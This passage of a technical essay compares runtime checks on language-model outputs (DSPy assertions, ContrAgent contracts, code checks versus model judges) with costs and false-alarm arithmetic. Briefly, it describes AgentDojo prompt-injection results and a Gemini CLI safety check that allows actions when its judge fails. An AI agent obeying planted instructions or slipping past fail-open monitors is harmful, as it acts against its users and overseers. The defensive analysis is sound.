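dspy.Assert(reply.amount <= fee, "Refund no more than the fee.")
dspy.Suggest(len(reply.text) < 400, "Keep the explanation short.")
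```

If either condition is false, the program repeats the request and includes the rejected reply and the message. If the retries run out, `Assert` stops the program, while `Suggest` logs the failure and lets it continue. Apart from the retries, they resemble the enforce and observe semantics in C++26, respectively.

Singhvi and colleagues tested the method, mainly with `Suggest`, on four tasks based on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They used 500 test examples and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model. The table shows some of the results without worked examples in the prompt:

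| Measure | No checks | Checks and retries |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz is valid JSON | 37.6% | 98.8% |
| Quiz is valid overall | 30.5% | 70.5% |
| Answer to a multi-step question is correct | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Tweet has no hashtags | 19.8% | 67.6% |
| Tweet contains the right answer | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Overall quality of tweet | 30.5% | 30.6% |

Retries greatly improved the properties that the program checked but didn't reliably improve what a user would care about. The tweets, for example, followed the hashtag rule far more often but contained the right answer less often. Singhvi and colleagues suspected that the suggestions conflicted, so that correcting one fault introduced another.

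Even the quiz results don't show that live checks were necessary. When DSPy automatically added worked examples to the prompt, every quiz was valid JSON without live checks, and 81.7 percent were valid overall. Using checks both to choose the examples and at run time raised the overall figure to 87.2 percent. The live checks probably helped, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

The main results don't measure delay or false alarms. Every retry is another call to the model, so a reply that needs two retries takes roughly three times as long as one that needs none.

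DSPy recommended `Assert` for development and `Suggest` for evaluation, and the checks had no effect until programmers activated them. This was close to the usual practice with C's `assert`.

The project has since deprecated these assertions and, according to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, replaced them with `BestOfN` and `Refine` in version 2.6. Both score each reply and stop when one reaches a threshold. `Refine` also has a model write advice for the next attempt. If no reply reaches the threshold, `BestOfN` returns the highest-scoring one, even if its score is zero. A bank that must never pay more than the fee would therefore have to check the amount again after `BestOfN` finishes.

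The software described in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, August 2025) also keeps running when a check fails. It checks that data has the right type, such as a number for an amount, and then applies preconditions to the input and postconditions to the output. After a failure, the model tries again with the error messages from all earlier attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the program returns either the unverified output or a safe default.

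The design takes its name from Meyer's Design by Contract, but the Eiffel tutorial warns most strongly against returning the unverified output without reporting the failed check to the calling code. Returning a safe default such as `pass_to_staff` avoids the problem.

The software can also ask the model to repair an input that breaks a precondition. This is reasonable if the customer's message contains the missing information. But if the customer never gave an account number, the model might make one up, and an invented number in the right format would pass a check that only tests the format.

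Leoveanu-Condrei describes a design but no experiment, and reports no test set, gain, delay or false-alarm rate. He proposes estimating how often a contract holds by sorting its conditions into groups and multiplying the groups' success rates, which assumes that the groups fail independently. If three groups each pass 90 percent of the time, the estimate is 73 percent, but if the same bad replies fail all three, the contract holds 90 percent of the time.

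### Blocking an action

A check on a single reply can miss a mistake in the order of events. For example, refunding a fee may be allowed only after a member of staff has approved it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that handles such rules. It checks each tool call (a model's request to run a routine such as `refund_fee`) before the program carries it out. Because it keeps a record of earlier calls, it can enforce "no refund before approval" or "at most two transfers".

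By default, ContrAgent blocks a call that breaks a rule. Whoever writes the rule can instead redirect the call to a safer action or refer it to a person. The model receives an explanation, for instance that it has to check the refund policy first. It can then choose another action and continue the job.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking. A written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. They ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared four arrangements:

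| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None (total 1.96 s) |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Code checks each call | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The code checks blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second model did, with hardly any loss of permitted ones. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while the code checks still blocked 98 percent.

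These results are impressive, but the test suits the method because the researchers wrote their rules from the same procedures that define the right outcomes. A real company's procedures may be vaguer or out of date. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

The researchers also applied the rules to recorded runs by 23 models. The rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5 percent for any model. They caught about three quarters of the unsafe runs overall, but only 55 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear why this is so far below the 98 percent in the live test. Perhaps the recorded agents had made subtler mistakes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from their collection. Weng and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary programs.

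### Replacing a bad answer

Blocking a bad answer isn't enough if the program has to tell the user something. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, July 2026) describes a program that answers questions about listed companies in five Korean corporate groups. Code selects approved facts for the model to use, then checks the answer it writes. Among other things, the answer must link to its sources, must not recommend buying or selling shares, and must not reveal internal record numbers. If the answer fails, the program uses a template to produce another one from the approved facts, without using a model.

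Ahn and Kim compared this with two alternatives, using Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 questions asked three times each. Ten of the questions were designed to provoke a violation, and these accounted for 30 of the 120 runs.

| Arrangement | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions wrongly refused | Runs with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Filter that passes, redacts or refuses | 0 | 4 | 88 |
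| Code checks with a template answer | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Rules in the prompt were enough for ordinary questions but failed on every provocative one. Those 30 answers still count as useful in the last column, so Ahn and Kim's standard of usefulness is not very demanding. The filter and the full system both checked answers with code, and neither let a violation through. The main difference was that when an answer failed the check, the filter often refused, while the full system had another answer ready.

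The false-refusal count of zero leaves out any good answers that the code wrongly rejected, because the reader gets a template answer instead, which is not counted as a refusal. The reader may have lost a better explanation without knowing it. The count of violations also depends on the wording that the checks recognise, so a cleverly phrased recommendation could pass the checks and go uncounted.

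In a separate test with three models, the code kept recommendations and internal records out of all 270 answers, but 72 runs failed some other check, such as the one on the answer's structure. Ahn and Kim's timings compare the program with and without stored copies of its source data, so they don't measure how much the checks slow it down.

### Checks by code and checks by another model

Every successful check described so far was a piece of code. The only model that acted as a judge, in the SOPBench test, made each task about 68 percent slower and blocked most of what the procedure allowed. Code checks made tasks about 7 percent slower. Most of that 7 percent presumably came from agents responding to blocked calls, and the checking itself probably added very little, since it took only 0.16 milliseconds per call in another of Xiao and colleagues' tests.

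That result came from one judge with one set of instructions, and in another comparison a model-based defence did somewhat better than rules. AgentDojo is a test in which outsiders plant instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. Without a defence, GPT-4o followed the planted instructions in 47.7 percent of cases. A defence that uses a model to remove tools the task doesn't seem to need reduced this to 6.8 percent. ContrAgent's rules, written without knowledge of the attacks, reduced it to 11.1 percent. With either defence, the agent completed 71.8 percent of its ordinary tasks, only slightly fewer than with none. The model-based defence added about half a second per call. With a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions, the agent completed only 41.9 percent of its ordinary tasks.

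Code can also check only conditions that a programmer can state exactly. It can compare a refund with a fee, but it can't easily tell whether an explanation is misleading. On 571 recorded agent conversations, ContrAgent's warnings were right 97 percent of the time and caught 87 percent of the unsafe cases. Most of the cases it missed depended on meaning rather than on which tools the agent had called. GPT-4o did worse as a judge of the same conversations, but a more elaborate system built around a Gemini model did better than ContrAgent.

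A second model also adds another call site, with all the problems that Weng and colleagues describe. Gemini CLI has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action. Five of the six routes through this code allow it. Later checks would have stopped the action if they had received an error, but the code returns an ordinary "allow" instead. Using a model as a judge therefore works only if code checks the judge's reply and refuses the action when the reply is missing or unusable.

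### False alarms and disabled checks

A false-alarm rate depends on what counts as acceptable. Xiao and colleagues also examined recorded customer-service conversations from the τ²-bench test, which normally scores only whether the agent reached the right result. Claude 3.7 got between 25 and 60 percent of tasks right on all four attempts, depending on the area of business. When the researchers also required it to obey every rule they could check, the figure was zero in all three areas.

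One rule caused most of this. The companies' policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did both at once in at least 97 percent of its successful conversations. Without that rule, between 19 and 59 percent of tasks were completed correctly on all four attempts with no violations. A check that halted the program whenever the rule was broken would have stopped nearly every successful conversation. Xiao and colleagues count these turns as real violations, as the policies require, but a company that mainly wants correct refunds would probably call them false alarms.

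A team with a check like that would be tempted to turn it off, but none of these studies followed teams in production, so they don't show how often that happens or why. The closest evidence is in the code that Weng and colleagues examined. Gemini CLI's policy check does nothing unless somebody enables it. The researchers also found 101 conditions that programs enforce on the main path but not on others. In one web-browsing agent, a policy check refuses an action, but the code that carries out the action never reads the decision. A snapshot of the code can't show whether developers weakened these checks deliberately or never finished them.

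DSPy's developers provided one way to disable assertions and another to suppress assertion errors and log them. These options show that the developers expected some programmers to want them, but they don't show how many programmers used them or whether they did so in production.

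## Which arguments carry over to model outputs

Some of the old arguments about removing checks from code fail when applied to checks on a model's reply, even though turning off DSPy's assertions looks a lot like setting `NDEBUG`.

### Output checks are input validation

Meyer thought developers could legitimately turn assertions off because a program without bugs never violates them. The bank's Python account could in principle be free of bugs. But the program that asks a model about fees can violate its assertions even if every line of its code is right, because the model may still reply with a £200 refund for a £2 fee. Weng and colleagues point out that a postcondition on a model's reply holds only where the program checks it, never by construction.

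Testing doesn't make the check redundant either. Suppose the model proposes a bad refund once in 1,000 messages. A test with 1,000 messages would miss the problem more than a third of the time, and without the check, a bank that handles 10,000 messages a day would then pay about ten bad refunds daily.

The test results may also go out of date. A model that another company runs over the internet doesn't meet Khlebnikov and Lakos's condition for asserting a configuration file's contents, because the company can change how it runs the model after the bank has tested it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect fabricated citations in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of the genuine citations in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September.

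A bad reply is therefore an expected event, like a customer asking for more money than the account holds. The bank should handle it with an ordinary `if`, which no setting removes:

```python
if reply["action"] == "refund_fee" and not 0 < reply["amount"] <= fee:
    pass_to_staff(message)                    # input validation
else:
    run(reply["action"], reply["amount"])

def refund_fee(amount, fee):
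    assert 0 < amount <= fee                  # false only if there is a bug
    ...
```

The `assert` inside `refund_fee` is still an assertion in Meyer's sense, and the old arguments about leaving assertions on apply to it unchanged. *ET* similarly says that a contract applies between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. A model is software, but for this purpose it counts as a human or an external device would.

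Sometimes the bank can make the check unnecessary. If the program looks up the fee in its own records and lets the model choose only the action, no reply can cause an excessive refund. Weng and colleagues call such a condition capability-bound. They found that, of the conditions that needed this protection, programs enforced only 25 percent this way and relied on a check in code for another 40 percent.

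### What a failed check reveals

Two of the premises behind Hoare's lifejacket analogy carry over easily to model outputs. An undetected error still does more harm in production, where the £200 is real money. Testing still leaves some errors, since the model can make a new one in any reply.

Hoare's analogy also depends on a failed check having found a real fault. That is nearly always true of `amount <= fee`, but many conditions on a model's reply are less exact. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the firm uses code that tests for materiality by searching for any mention of a conflict, the code will approve every disclosure that mentions one.

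A second model can make the judgement, but it may raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. At the rates they measured in September, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of the 20 but also flag about 158 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. An organiser who automatically rejected papers because of these flags would mostly reject the work of honest authors.

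The false-alarm rate is also hard to know in advance. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instructions, the same model's rate changed by 10 to 37 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 41 to 76 percent on a set with papers newer than its training data. A team that uses a model as a judge has to measure the rate on its own material and remeasure it periodically.

### Speed and price

The speed objection barely applies to checks written in code. Testing whether a million-item table is sorted takes about a thousandth of a second. That is too slow to do on every fast search, but it adds only 0.05 percent to a model call that takes two seconds.

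The objection that checks slow a program down applies again when a second model judges the output, because the judge can easily double a customer's wait. The models that Kim and colleagues tested typically took 1 to 10 seconds per citation, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 19.

It also costs money. Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 50. Anthropic's *Pricing* and the list prices of OpenAI for autumn 2026 give these figures:

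| Judge | Dollars per million tokens read / written | One check | A million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | $0.000225 | $225 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | $0.009 | $9,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 | $0.0225 | $22,500 |

The cheapest judge may not be the cheapest choice. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the smaller open models flagged more than 95 percent of all citations, so a person would have had to check nearly everything anyway. (They did not test the models in the table.)

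A better way to save money is to use code for the checks it can handle and call a judge only for the rest. Kim and colleagues combined a rule-based tool with Sonnet 4.6, which could look up records in databases. Together they caught 99.0 percent of fabricated citations, with 3.7 percent false alarms. Sonnet alone caught 91.6 percent, with 16.1 percent false alarms. Kim and colleagues had developed the tool alongside the test, so they treat the combined result as a best case.

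Somebody still has to decide which conditions code can settle, and models don't do this reliably. When Rhodes asked four models to sort conditions taken from regulations, they disagreed on 65 percent of those from the EU's AI Act and 52 percent of those from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Sending a date comparison to a judge wastes money, which shows up on the bill. Sending a question of judgement to code is harder to notice, because the resulting approvals look like any others.

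### Stopping and trying again

Stopping still limits the damage, because the program hasn't yet paid the £200. It also usually does less harm than stopping an ordinary program, because the bank can withhold one reply and pass one message to a member of staff without shutting anything down.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a retry may produce a good reply, but a programmer who reruns the request may not see the error. The program should therefore save the request, the rejected reply and the name of the model, since the line number of the failed check won't explain much.

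*ET* has a pattern that suits retries well. A routine tries to read a character from a file, up to a maximum number of times. If every attempt fails, it sets the variable `failed` to true, which the caller can test.

The limit matters more if the check is imprecise, because every false alarm leads to another model call. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the average number of attempts as 1/*s*, where *s* is the chance that the program accepts an attempt. Suppose 5 percent of replies are wrong and the check rejects 70 percent of those. If it also rejects 2 percent of good replies, the program needs 1.06 attempts on average. If it rejects 30 percent of good replies, the program needs 1.47. Requiring each reply to pass the check three times at that 30 percent rate would raise the average to about three attempts, because only about a third of good replies would get through. These figures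 assume that attempts are independent, but a model that gets a message wrong once may well get it wrong every time.

### When to keep an output check on

The inequality from Hoare's side of the debate counted events per year and assumed that a check catches every violation. For a model, it is easier to count per reply and to allow for missed errors:

- *p* is the share of replies that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong replies that the check rejects.
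- *f* is the share of good replies that the check rejects.
- *L* is the loss when the program acts on a wrong reply.
- *c* is the cost of a stop, such as a staff member's time.
- *k* is the cost of running the check once.

Without the check, the average loss per reply is *pL*. With it, the bank always pays *k*. It still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors that get through, and it pays for two kinds of stop: *pdc* for the errors it catches and (1 − *p*)*fc* for false alarms. The check is worth keeping if this total is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

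*p* × *d* × (*L* − *c*) > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

The left side is what the bank saves when the check stops replies that would have caused losses. The right side is what it costs the bank to run the check and to have good replies stopped.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing between a weaker and a stronger check. The stronger check is worth using if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it avoids. The rule has no term for false alarms, but it accounts for errors that arise after the check runs. For example, checking the customer's record before the call won't help if the model then misreads it.

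Suppose the bank uses a second model to run two checks. The entitlement check tests whether the customer should get a refund, and the politeness check tests whether the explanation is courteous. For both, let a stop cost 1 unit, with *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.01. If a stop takes a dollar's worth of staff time, this *k* is about the price for Claude Opus 5.5 in the table above.

| | Entitlement check | Politeness check |
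|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong reply, *L* | 20 | 3 |
| False-alarm rate, *f* | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Left side | 0.05 × 0.7 × 19 = 0.665 | 0.05 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.07 |
| Right side | 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029 | 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.295 |
| Decision | Keep | Remove, or only log |

The politeness check performs badly because only 11 percent of the replies it rejects are rude. Sending a rejected reply loses 0.33 units on average, while stopping it loses 1, so the bank would do better to ignore the check. Logging the failure avoids stopping the reply and adds a loss of only *k*, but even that is worthwhile only if somebody reads the log.

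The bank could also send every message to staff instead of using the model's replies. That costs 1 unit per message, the same amount the unchecked program loses on wrong refunds (0.05 × 20). With the entitlement check on, the cost falls to 0.364, so in this example the model saves the bank money only because of the check.

If an error would be serious enough, though, even a passed check doesn't justify acting. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that checking before an action is worthwhile only when the consequences of an error fall within a certain range. Whatever the check finds, the agent should act if the consequences are below that range and refuse if they are above it. With the figures above, the entitlement check is useful when *L* is between about 1.8 and 62, and the politeness check when *L* is between about 9.4 and 45.

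The bank also has to measure *d* and *f*. Staff can count the false alarms by reviewing the rejected replies, but they also have to review a sample of the accepted ones to find errors that the check missed. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns from such reviews which of several checks to use for each reply, while keeping wrong approvals and wrong rejections below set limits.

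### Will better models make the checks unnecessary?

A natural objection is that models keep improving, so a check that pays for itself today will soon be a waste. In the rule, improvement means a smaller *p*. This is what happens to the entitlement check if nothing else changes:

| Wrong replies, *p* | Left side | Right side | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.665 | 0.029 | 65% |
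| 1% | 0.133 | 0.030 | 26% |
| 0.2% | 0.027 | 0.030 | 7% |

The objection is partly right. The entitlement check stops being worth running once the model makes fewer than about one error in 440 replies. The politeness check isn't worth running even now, because the model would have to be rude in more than 18 percent of its replies to justify it.

A precise check in code, by contrast, is worthwhile even when errors are very rare. Suppose the test `amount <= fee` catches half of all wrong refunds, never rejects a good one, and costs a millionth as much as a stop, which is surely an overestimate. The check is then worth running as long as the model proposes at least about one wrong refund in ten million replies. Nobody could establish by testing that the rate is lower than that, so the bank should leave the check on.

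The other terms will probably change too. People will probably trust a better model with larger decisions. If *p* falls to 0.2 percent but the bank lets the model handle sums ten times as large, *L* rises to 200 and the left side is 0.28, so the entitlement check is again worth running. Better models should also be better judges. With *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.002, the check is worth running at an error rate of 0.2 percent even if *L* is still 20.

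And *p* depends on attackers as well as on the model's skill. An outsider who plants instructions in a message can make errors much more common for as long as the attack works. The bank can learn little about the error rate during an attack from an average over months without one.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *d* as the same for every error, but a second model may miss exactly the errors that the first one makes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine workers that vote on an answer and a verifier that can replace the majority's verdict. In one setting, each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time in ordinary cases and 90 percent of the time in the 10 percent of cases where something misleads them all. The majority is then wrong in 11.8 percent of all cases. A verifier that is wrong 2 percent of the time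 in both kinds of case reduces this to 2 percent. If the verifier is just as accurate in ordinary cases but always wrong when the workers are misled, the error rate stays at 11.8 percent and the bank gains nothing from paying for it.

Rhodes found an example of shared errors. On a set of rules for an AI agent, all four models agreed that code could settle 41 conditions, but seven of these needed judgement. A fifth model approved all seven too. The count is approximate because a model also supplied the reference answers. The same problem can distort a bank's estimate of *d*. If another model decides which replies were wrong, it may miss the same errors as the judge and make the judge look better than it is, so people should label at least some of the sample.

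False alarms also add up over a long task. An agent that takes 20 steps, each with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 33 percent chance of at least one if the steps are independent. For such tasks, the useful figure is the false-alarm rate for the whole run. *E-valuator* (2025) describes how to turn a judge's step-by-step scores into alarms while limiting the share of successful runs that are wrongly flagged.

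The rule also uses averages. A bank that could survive a thousand £20 losses might not survive one loss of £20 million, so it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the large one.

Finally, checks change how people work. Developers can't honestly follow the advice in *ET* to write as if monitoring will be off, since an output check has to stay on. If they write a careless prompt because they expect the entitlement check to catch the mistakes, and *p* rises from 5 to 8 percent, the bank loses about a third of what the check was saving. Staff who review the alarms may get careless too. When 14 out of 15 alarms are false, as at the bottom of the last table, a tired reviewer will probably start approving everything, which lowers *d* even though the check hasn't changed.

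Abrahams's worry about permanent assertions also applies here. The bank can address it as Chromium's developers do, by having each new fuzzy check only log its failures at first. Staff can then measure *f* on real messages before the check stops any.
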